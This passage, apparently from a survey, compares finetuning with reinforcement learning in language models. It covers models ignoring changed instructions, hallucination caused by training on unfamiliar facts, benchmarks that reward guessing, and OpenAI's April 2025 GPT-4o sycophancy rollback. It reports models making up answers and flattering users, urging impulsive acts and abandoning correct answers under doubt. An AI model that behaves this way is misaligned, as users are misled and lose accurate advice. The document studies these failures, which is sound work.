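A model might fail such a test because the unfamiliar prompt makes it play badly, or because it plays well but uses the old commands. To tell these explanations apart, Lin and colleagues built what they call a fake environment, in which the prompt contains the new instructions but the program scores answers by the old ones. A model that plays badly because of the prompt would fail there too, but one that ignores the new instructions and uses the old commands would succeed.

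On Sokoban, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles under the original commands, none under any of the new ones, and 93% in the fake environment. Llama solved 92%, none and 90%. The models had learned to solve the puzzles and to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed.

The finetuning caused this. Lin and colleagues tracked how often answers used permitted commands or the right card values, whether or not the answers solved the puzzle. This share was high early in training, then dropped quickly. The models could follow changed instructions at first, but stopped doing so as they trained on demonstrations that never required it.

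### Varying the instructions

If an unchanging instruction is the cause, varying it during training should help. For Sokoban, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands in each example with randomly chosen words and explained in the prompt what each word meant. For the card game, they used several sets of values, such as 8 for every face card, or 7, 8 and 9 for jack, queen and king. They also tried demonstrations that include the reasoning steps before the answer. The tables give success rates in per cent, with Qwen's figure first and Llama's second.

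| Sokoban training | Original commands | Letters | Digits | Mixed symbols | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed commands | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 93 / 90 |
| Answers only, varied commands | 91 / 91 | 92 / 89 | 89 / 91 | 84 / 85 | 0 / 0 |
| Worked reasoning, fixed commands | 100 / 99 | 73 / 32 | 80 / 43 | 22 / 21 | 3 / 32 |
| Worked reasoning, varied commands | 100 / 99 | 97 / 95 | 98 / 95 | 100 / 99 | 0 / 0 |
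| Reinforcement learning | 90 / 43 | 76 / 18 | 69 / 28 | 55 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

| Card game training | All face cards 10 | All 5 | All 7 | 11, 12 and 13 | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed rule | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 1 / 68 |
| Answers only, varied rules | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 70 / 72 | 7 / 6 | 0 / 0 |
| Worked reasoning, fixed rule | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 90 / 93 | 86 / 86 | 0 / 0 |
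| Worked reasoning, varied rules | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 0 / 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 87 / 83 | 80 / 76 | 5 / 0 |

On Sokoban, varying the commands during training raised the models' success with new commands from zero to between 84% and 92%. The models still learned only from demonstrations, using the ordinary likelihood loss.

Varied rules helped a great deal on the card game when face cards counted as 5 or 7, but success stayed at 6% or 7% on Chu and colleagues' test, where they counted as 11, 12 and 13. A model trained only on numbers up to 10 may process the instruction that a king is worth 13 and still be unable to calculate with 13. Consistent with this, the models trained on answers alone solved at most 4% of hands when Lin and colleagues dealt cards worth 14 to 19, a test with no rule change to overlook. Ignoring the instruction was therefore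 only part of the problem in the original experiment.

The fake-environment explanation doesn't fit Qwen's results on the card game. Qwen solved only 1% of hands in the fake environment, so it was not counting kings as 10. It still solved some hands when face cards counted as 5 or 7, and Lin and colleagues found that it still applied the stated values moderately often.

Worked reasoning accounted for most of the improvement on unfamiliar numbers, raising success to 86% under the original test rule even when the rule was fixed in training. Adding varied rules raised it to 89%, above the 80% and 76% that reinforcement learning reached. However, the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3 model that the researchers had first trained on the same task by reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and kept the correct ones. The demonstrations therefore already reflected trial and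 error against a checking program, so the comparison doesn't show that finetuning could reach these results without that trial and error.

Reinforcement learning was also at a disadvantage in some comparisons. Llama trained this way solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles under the original commands, so its poor results with new commands may just reflect unsuccessful training. For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the saved version of the model with the best average on these same tests, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

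### What fixed instructions leave unexplained

Chu and colleagues also used a single rule throughout reinforcement learning, yet the model got better under the new rule. Fixed instructions therefore can't explain why the methods differ unless something protects reinforcement learning from their effect.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which may keep the model closer to where it started. Lin and colleagues cite studies that found reinforcement learning moves a model less than finetuning does, and they tested the idea by adding a KL penalty to finetuning. The penalty helped unevenly. At its strongest, Llama solved 77% of Sokoban puzzles with mixed symbols but only 9% with letters, and its success with the original commands fell to 78%. On the card game, the same penalty cut Llama's success under the trained rule from 71% to 10%.

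Worked reasoning may also help, because a model that reasons in words before it answers can go back to the rule and work out what a king is worth. In Lin and colleagues' card game, finetuning on worked reasoning with a fixed rule did at least as well under new rules as reinforcement learning did. Their reinforcement learning also started from a model briefly finetuned on worked reasoning, so both methods used it. Chu and colleagues' demonstrations listed the card values before the equation but included no reasoning, so a finetuned model could fill in that list with memorised values.

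Neither explanation covers one 2025 result. Chu and colleagues trained a model on images of black cards and tested it on red ones. The rules stayed the same, so there was no new instruction to ignore. Finetuning cut the success rate from 23.6% to 13.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 41.2%. The finetuned model had become worse at recognising the cards, perhaps because most of the tokens it learned to reproduce were in the equation rather than the list of cards.

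### Eight answers to every question

The two methods also learn from different amounts of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning typically generates several answers to each question, while finetuning often uses one. They trained Qwen2.5, again with 7 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on twelve other question sets, covering subjects such as science, planning and reading comprehension.

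Their reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates eight answers to a question and compares them with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the weight of that answer in training is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and two of the eight are correct. Each correct answer then has a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

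The model's average on the twelve tests rose from 33.8 to 43.8 with reinforcement learning. Finetuning on one correct answer per question did less well. Hou and colleagues then built larger finetuning sets, with about 138,000 answers, to match everything reinforcement learning had generated. They took the answers from two sources, the model they had just trained by reinforcement learning and a larger model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. Average scores after finetuning were:

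| Source of the answers | One correct answer per question | About 138,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| RL-trained model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% RL-trained model, 90% Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Finetuning did about as well as reinforcement learning when the totals were matched and the answers came from the RL-trained model. The 90/10 mixture led by 0.6 points, and Hou and colleagues claim that it does better, but that lead is about the size of the uncertainty from the choice of test questions alone. They trained each model only once because of cost, so there is also unmeasured variation between training runs. On another Qwen model, the best mixture was 50/50, and it beat reinforcement learning by 0.1 points.

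The source of the answers mattered even more than their number. Finetuning on all 138,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, the larger and stronger model, scored seven points below reinforcement learning. Replacing a tenth of them with answers from the RL-trained model recovered more than four of those points. Hou and colleagues suggest that answers from a model close to the one in training are easier to learn from. This result shows that demonstrations can pass on what reinforcement learning found, which is useful for training further models cheaply, but finetuning succeeded only after someone had run reinforcement learning.

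About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers were wrong. Finetuning on only the roughly 39,600 correct ones came close to reinforcement learning, and adding the wrong ones closed most of the remaining gap. This is odd because finetuning imitates its training examples, including the wrong ones. Hou and colleagues had two language models assess 10,000 wrong answers from each source, and the models rated the steps before the final answer as correct or mostly correct in 91% and 82% of cases. Most of the wrong answers may therefore be sound reasoning with an error near the end.

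### Rare methods

Hou and colleagues think that a larger set of answers helps because it contains more ways of solving a problem. They had a language model label the methods used in each answer, such as modular arithmetic or proof by contradiction. With one answer per question from the RL-trained model, the set covered 101 methods, and with eight it covered 132. Training for several passes on the smaller set gave lower scores than training once on the larger set with the same amount of compute.

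A simplified analysis in the paper shows why coverage might matter more for finetuning. Suppose a question $x$ has $K$ correct answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$, and a share $q_k$ of the demonstrations use answer $a_k$. The two objectives are then

$$\text{expected reward} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_\theta(a_k\mid x), \qquad \text{likelihood loss} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log p_\theta(a_k\mid x).$$

The reward depends only on the total probability of correct answers. The likelihood loss pushes the model towards using each method as often as the demonstrators did, so a method that is rare in the demonstrations stays rare in the model's answers.

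Hou and colleagues study a network with one attention layer after a single training step. Reinforcement learning gives each of the $K$ correct answers a probability close to $1/K$. They then pose new questions for which only one of these answers is correct. The RL-trained network's error is at most of order $1/K^3$. The finetuned network does as well if the needed answer made up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations, but is right at most half the time if its share was $1/K$ or less. For $K = 1{,}000$, these shares are about 14% and 0.1%. The even spread under reinforcement learning is partly due to the set-up, because the network starts out treating all the correct answers alike and the reward itself doesn't favour variety.

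The scores on the twelve tests may also depend on whether the model gives its answer in a form the grading program can read, which is a simpler skill than reasoning. MMLU-Pro, one of the tests, offers up to ten options per question, so guessing gets about 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, compared with 45.7% after reinforcement learning and 1.1% after finetuning on one answer per question from Qwen3-14B. A score that far below guessing probably means the grading program often found no usable answer in the output. MMLU-Pro and two other tests account for about four fifths of the average gain from reinforcement learning, and some of that gain may come from finishing answers in a readable form.

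None of the twelve tests changes a rule that the model learned in training. They measure whether training on mathematics helps with other subjects, so Hou and colleagues' result does not show that more answers would have prevented the finetuned model's failure in the card game. Even a million varied solutions would give a model no example of a changed rule if a king were worth 10 in all of them.

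### Hard examples and short training

GRPO also skips questions whose eight answers are all right or all wrong, because every reward then equals the mean and every weight is zero. Finetuning trains the model on demonstrations for all questions, including those far too hard for it. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, tested whether this difference matters for models that process images. They sorted training examples by whether a model got all, some or none of eight attempts right, and finetuned it on each group separately.

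Trained on the hard group, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 78.3% to 85.3% at naming objects in ordinary photographs, but fell from 57.3% to 43.3% on drawings and other artistic versions. Trained on the middle group, it improved as much on photographs and gained slightly on the artistic versions. Lu and colleagues report that finetuning without the hard examples did better than reinforcement learning on unfamiliar images. Hou and colleagues similarly found that leaving out questions that reinforcement learning never solved improved finetuned models on other subjects, even though it made the training set smaller.

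Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that researchers may also have stopped training too soon. They finetuned pretrained models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. Scores on other subjects, such as programming and science, often fell at first and then recovered, ending above where they started. At a fixed number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave a score of 59.9% on the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. This seems to contradict Hou and colleagues' finding that new answers help more than repeated ones. The two teams used different models, training settings and lengths of reasoning, and neither explains the difference.

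Ren and colleagues got a benefit even from Countdown, a game much like the one in Chu and colleagues' experiment, in which players also combine given numbers to reach a target. Finetuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked reasoning for Countdown raised its score on the MATH-500 problems from 77.8% to 91.5%, and on GPQA-Diamond from 44.1% to 53.0%. Its score for following instructions fell from 64.2% to 61.3%. A weaker model gained less than one point on MATH-500, and its instruction score fell by more than eleven points. A model can therefore learn general reasoning habits, such as checking its work, from a narrow game while getting worse at following instructions.

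The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes finetuning as able to generalise under suitable conditions. It also notes that some reported improvements over plain finetuning followed by reinforcement learning came from bugs in the training software. With the bugs fixed, the plain sequence, which Chu and colleagues used, did best.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

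Users want models to follow their instructions, so a finetuned model that keeps counting a king as 10 when told otherwise would disappoint them. But the experiments suggest ways to fix this with better demonstrations, without comparisons.

The programs that supplied the rewards also could not measure preferences. For the hand with the ace, three, king and six, the program gives 5 points to any valid equation. Someone who asks for help with the game might want a hint, an explanation or the neatest solution, but a program that checks whether the total is 24 can't detect any of these. Reward models might help because judging is easier than writing, but that theory doesn't need to hold here, because the checking program is given rather than learned.

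Ren and colleagues happen to have measured both correctness and a stand-in for preference. They finetuned the same pretrained models on mathematics solutions either with the long reasoning or with only the final write-up. They then tested the models on MATH-500 and on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, where a reward model scored the answers:

| Model | MATH-500, with reasoning | MATH-500, write-up only | Reward score, with reasoning | Reward score, write-up only |
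|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 95.1% | 82.4% | 1.42 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.1% | 77.4% | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 80.3% | 57.9% | 0.93 | 1.23 |

For all three models, the training that gave higher accuracy in mathematics gave lower reward model scores on open-ended requests. A developer who picked the training data by mathematical accuracy would therefore have picked the model with the lower reward model score every time. This doesn't mean that people dislike correct answers, because a reward model only estimates what people would choose and the two tests use different prompts.

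## Questions beyond the model's knowledge: how correct answers can teach guessing

Finetuning on card games failed when the rule changed and the model kept using the one it had memorised. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023 that demonstrations can do harm even when the instructions stay the same and every answer is correct, because some correct answers teach a model to guess.

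### Schulman's argument

The Decoder, a news site that reported on the lecture, gives two of his examples. A demonstration might answer the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi". If the model picked up this fact in pretraining, finetuning teaches it to answer questions with what it knows. Another might give "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the pretraining text never mentioned that film, the model has no basis for the answer, but the likelihood loss still rewards it for giving one. This can teach the model to respond to other questions with something that sounds like an answer.

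The same demonstration is therefore good for one model and bad for another, and labelers can't see which facts a given model has learned. Schulman thought the same problem arose when a stronger model writes the demonstrations, and predicted that small models finetuned on ChatGPT's answers would make things up more often. The imitation models that Gudibande and colleagues tested a month later did get worse at factual questions, although the change in format may explain the decline.

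Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a note responding to the lecture, limits the argument to questions that a model has to answer from memory, which excludes summarising a supplied text or writing a story. He thinks finetuning on a fact missing from the model's memory can have two effects. The model may memorise that one answer, which is harmless but not much use, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. He concludes that developers must use reinforcement learning, since invented answers are usually wrong and will score badly in the long run.

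Goldberg says that this argument "provably holds", but experiments would have to show whether a model generalises this way. Under the note, one reader objected that finetuning can change all of a model's weights, so it might add the new fact to what the model knows, as pretraining does. Another objected that in the InstructGPT paper, the model trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than the models trained with RLHF. A third reader replied that this was true only of the largest model. The paper measured invention on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only the supplied text, so the result has little bearing on questions answered from memory.

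### Sorting facts by what a model knows

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a medium-sized Google model that had only been pretrained. "Hallucination" is the usual word for a plausible falsehood from a language model. The researchers used short factual questions generated from Wikidata, a public database, covering 12 kinds of fact, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

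They first had to find out which answers the model knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time recorded its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. This makes 170 answers per question, and more than 15 million in all. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

| Group | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
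|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

A model might know a fact and still fail to produce it in 170 attempts. But the sorting seems to have worked, because none of the finetuned models in the main comparison of the four groups answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

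### Learning new facts and losing old ones

The researchers finetuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had learned all the examples. By then, when half the examples were unknown, accuracy on the test questions had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%.

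None of the test questions appeared in the finetuning data, so the model had to answer them from what it had learned in pretraining. To check that the unknown examples caused the fall in accuracy, Gekhman and colleagues removed them and trained on the rest. Removing them made almost no difference at the best stopping point. After 50 passes through the data, the models trained without them did clearly better and had lost very little accuracy since their peak. The unknown examples therefore reduced accuracy only after the model learned them.

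The relationship was close to linear. If $k$ is the number of known examples the model has learned as a share of the whole dataset, and $u$ is the same for unknown examples, the researchers' fitted equation is

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

When half the examples in a dataset are unknown to the model, learning all the unknown ones raises $u$ from 0 to 0.5 and lowers accuracy by about 4 points, which matches the measured drop. Accuracy also fell on seven kinds of fact that were absent from the finetuning data, with a coefficient of −3.0 for unknown examples. Learning where an unfamiliar place is can therefore make a model less accurate about who founded a company.

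The researchers also finetuned models on one group of facts at a time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best stopping point and then after 50 passes:

| Finetuning data | All test questions | Highly known test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 |
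| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 |

After 50 passes through correct but unfamiliar answers, the model missed nearly half of the questions it had reliably answered before finetuning. Training on facts the model only sometimes got right worked best. The researchers take this as evidence against the strong reading of the LIMA team's hypothesis, since the choice of examples affected how well the model used its knowledge, not just its style.

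### Guessing or forgetting

These results differ somewhat from what Schulman predicted. He worried that a model would answer when it should admit ignorance. In Gekhman and colleagues' main experiments, every model answered every question, whatever the finetuning data, so willingness to answer could not vary. They instead measured how often a model gave wrong answers to questions it had previously been able to answer.

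They think the model learned to give answers that have no basis in its knowledge, and the losses on unrelated kinds of fact support this. But finetuning could also have damaged the stored facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study by Sun and colleagues that points to a third possibility. After a model learned new facts, the words of the new answers became much more probable even in irrelevant contexts, so the model may use them to answer the wrong questions.

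An experiment by Kang and colleagues (2024) comes closer to Schulman's claim. They found that when a finetuned model is asked a question it can't answer, its response resembles the responses to unfamiliar questions in its finetuning data. If those responses were confident, the model also answers confidently.

Other work from 2024 is consistent with the main result. Gekhman and colleagues cite one study in which models finetuned on well-known facts were more accurate than models finetuned on obscure ones. In another study they cite, finetuning on demonstrations written with the help of a search system made a model less factual, perhaps because the demonstrations contained facts that were new to the model. The developers of Llama 3 chose finetuning examples to match the model's existing knowledge.

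However, the evidence has clear limits. Gekhman and colleagues used one model and questions with answers a few words long. They did not mix in other kinds of instruction, as a developer would, and did not test long answers, which may contain one new fact among many familiar ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* argues that most earlier studies also focused on short questions and mixed different types of knowledge in training, which makes it hard to tell which type causes hallucinations.

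The harm also depends on how long training lasts. A developer can avoid most of it by stopping when accuracy on held-out questions peaks. This is harder when a model learns many tasks at once, each with a different best stopping point. Ouyang and colleagues kept training their demonstration-only model for 16 passes because labelers' ratings were still rising. Gekhman and colleagues' figures don't show whether that model lost facts, but a developer who watches only the ratings might not notice such a loss.

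### Demonstrations of "I don't know"

Removing unknown facts has a drawback, because a model that never sees an unanswerable question can't learn how to respond to one. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". In the dataset that was half unknown, this changed the results as follows:

| | Original answers, best stopping point | Original answers, 50 passes | "I don't know", best stopping point | "I don't know", 50 passes |
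|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 100% | 58.7% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy on those | 43.0% | 38.8% | 61.8% | 61.8% |

Accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer no longer fell with longer training. The method is still instruction finetuning with the ordinary likelihood loss, so Goldberg was too quick to say that developers must use reinforcement learning. The researchers avoided the labeler's problem by measuring what the model knew before choosing each demonstration. But this takes a lot of resources, and another model would need different demonstrations.

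Multiplying the two rows gives each model's results as a percentage of all questions. At the best stopping point, the model trained on the original answers got 43.0% right and 57.0% wrong. The other model got 36.3% right and 22.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. It gave about 7 fewer correct answers per 100 questions, but also about 35 fewer wrong ones. Users would be better off with it if a wrong answer does them more than a fifth as much harm as a right answer does them good. However, a developer who compared the two models on accuracy would choose the one that always answers.

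### What a guess is worth

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers make this choice all the time, because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and errors cost nothing, guessing earns

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0 = 0.3$$

points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. The model should guess. If each error costs 3 points, guessing earns

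$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8,$$

and the model should abstain. In general, with confidence $p$ and a cost of $L$ points per error, guessing is worthwhile only if

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

A penalty of 3 points therefore sets the threshold at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. When errors carry no penalty, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

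Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR, which several finetuning studies used to measure progress. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model score answers from 1 to 10, but its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains some made-up information.

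A user's interests are often closer to the second calculation. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in the autumn. A user would normally see only one of these dates, and couldn't tell from it that the model would have given a different one if asked again. "I don't know" is less satisfying to read, but the user then knows to look elsewhere. The stakes also vary. Someone playing a pub quiz would rather have a guess than no answer, and Kalai and colleagues note in a later article that inventing the meaning of an acronym matters less than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

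### Guessing before and after finetuning

Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors begin in pretraining, before the model sees any demonstrations. Pretraining makes a model's probabilities match its training text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which the model could work them out. The researchers prove that, under simplified conditions, the model's rate of false answers about such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the text contains no errors and includes many examples of "I don't know".

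So Schulman's mechanism can't be the only source of invented answers. But the proof covers pretrained models, and OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, stresses that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. Later training could teach it to do so, but Kalai and colleagues think the way developers grade models discourages abstaining.

The same reasoning undermines Goldberg's hope that reinforcement learning will discourage invention by itself. Suppose a model is trained with GRPO, which here compares eight answers to the same question, and a verifiable reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If two answers are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know", the abstention gets the same weight as each wrong answer, about −0.6, so training discourages admitting ignorance as strongly as making a mistake. Goldberg suggests a better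 reward, with high scores for right answers, fairly low ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors. He warns that it is hard to get right, since a model may learn to abstain too often, or may never say "I don't know" and so never receive the reward for it. He would first teach the phrase with some demonstrations.

### Testing the incentive

Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, called the 2025 work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment that tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. The researchers then tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges that its two answers disagree.

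The article reports average scores with no penalty and with a penalty of one point per error. The difference between the two is the share of wrong answers, which gives these percentages:

| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
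| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check reduced every model's errors, and for three models it cut them by about two thirds. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave the check out.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks should state the penalty for errors in the question itself. With a one-point penalty, all four models scored higher when they were told about it than when they were not. GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and adding the check raised it to 0.30. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check. They were still far too confident, and would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

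The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful remedy. The researchers did not train any models under different scoring rules, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from developers trying to raise those scores. They also acknowledge that real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, and that dividing responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out useful ones, such as a guess labelled as a guess.

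### When labelers can't check

Preference training lets labelers prefer an honest "I don't know" to a false answer, but only if they notice that the answer is false. According to The Decoder, Schulman conceded in his lecture that RLHF relies on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labelers may lack the information to verify a claim. In the abstract for another talk later that year, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) called RLHF a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get.

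Gudibande and colleagues' labelers rated confident imitations of ChatGPT highly. Such labelers may also prefer a confident made-up answer to one that declines to answer. A model can learn to please people at the expense of the truth in other ways, such as flattery.

There is also evidence that preference training makes models more truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which RLHF or DPO reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. OLMo 2 also scored higher on TruthfulQA after DPO. These results are compatible with Schulman's worry. With a popular myth, unlike an obscure birthday, a labeler can often recognise the error and the model has usually seen the correct account in pretraining. Training then only has to make the model choose the better of two answers it has already learned.

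Better fact-checking would help, but comparisons have a limitation that remains even if labelers never make a mistake. Suppose they always prefer a true answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a false answer. Suppose also that the reward model can't tell whether a particular answer is true, and learns only how often answers to that kind of question are. If the model's guesses are right 60% of the time, they win 60% of comparisons against "I don't know". The Bradley-Terry model then scores a guess higher by

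$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41,$$

so RLHF teaches the model to guess. For a user who loses 3 points by an error, that guess is worth $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$. Under these assumptions the threshold for guessing is always 50%, because each comparison records which response was better and not by how much. Schulman made a similar complaint about OpenAI's reward model, which he said gave no effective signal of how much better or more correct one answer was than another. To teach a model to be 75% sure before it names a drug dose, a developer would have to tell it, or the labelers, what a mistake costs.

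## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when user ratings mislead

In most of the cases so far, hired labelers judged the answers and had to guess what users wanted. A developer can instead ask the users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on ratings from ChatGPT users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

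Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users when they should be corrected.

### What OpenAI changed and what it knew

OpenAI explained the incident in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025, and gave more detail about training and testing in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

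Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. None of the testers named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI released the model because users liked it.

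The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's explanation of why the model became sycophantic is less certain than its record of what it did. In its May post, OpenAI says that the changes together probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could have tested these explanations by retraining the model with one change removed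 at a time, but neither post reports such a test or gives figures from the user trial.

The April post was more definite, saying that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and that this made the model overly supportive. It also described thumbs ratings as feedback OpenAI already used to teach its models, whereas the May post calls them an additional reward introduced with this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought the update was the first time OpenAI had used such a reward and that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

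### From a click to a habit

The suspected mechanism begins with users rating answers moments after reading them, before acting on any advice. Agreement is pleasant, so agreeable answers get slightly better ratings. A reward model fitted to those ratings learns that agreement predicts approval. Reinforcement learning then makes agreeable answers more common, even when agreement is a mistake.

The last step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose many people ask whether to send an angry email to their manager, and the model encourages half of them and advises the other half to wait. If encouragement wins 55% of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score advantage of

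$$\log\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 0.20.$$

With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of encouragement by $e^{0.20/0.1}$, or about 7.4. The model would then encourage 88% of people to send the email, although almost half of the raters preferred the advice to wait.

Similar arithmetic shows how changes that look harmless separately could cause trouble together. Let the main reward score encouragement 0.3 lower than caution, and let the users' ratings score it 0.5 higher. If the main reward has weight $w$ and the ratings have the rest, the total advantage of encouragement is

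$$-0.3\,w + 0.5\,(1-w).$$

At $w = 0.7$ this is −0.06, so training penalises encouragement. A change that cuts $w$ to 0.65 leaves the total negative, at −0.02. A second change of the same size brings it to +0.02, so training favours encouragement. A developer who tested each change separately would miss the reversal. The numbers are invented, but they fit OpenAI's account that the main reward lost influence.

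A thumbs rating also contains less information than a comparison. The user sees one answer and reports whether it pleased them, without knowing what a more candid answer would have looked like. The problem was in the ratings themselves. This differs from over-optimisation, because users may really have given the high ratings that the reward predicted.

### Agreement in comparison data

Two years earlier, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had found signs of this mechanism when they tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often dropped correct answers when the user expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked whether it was sure.

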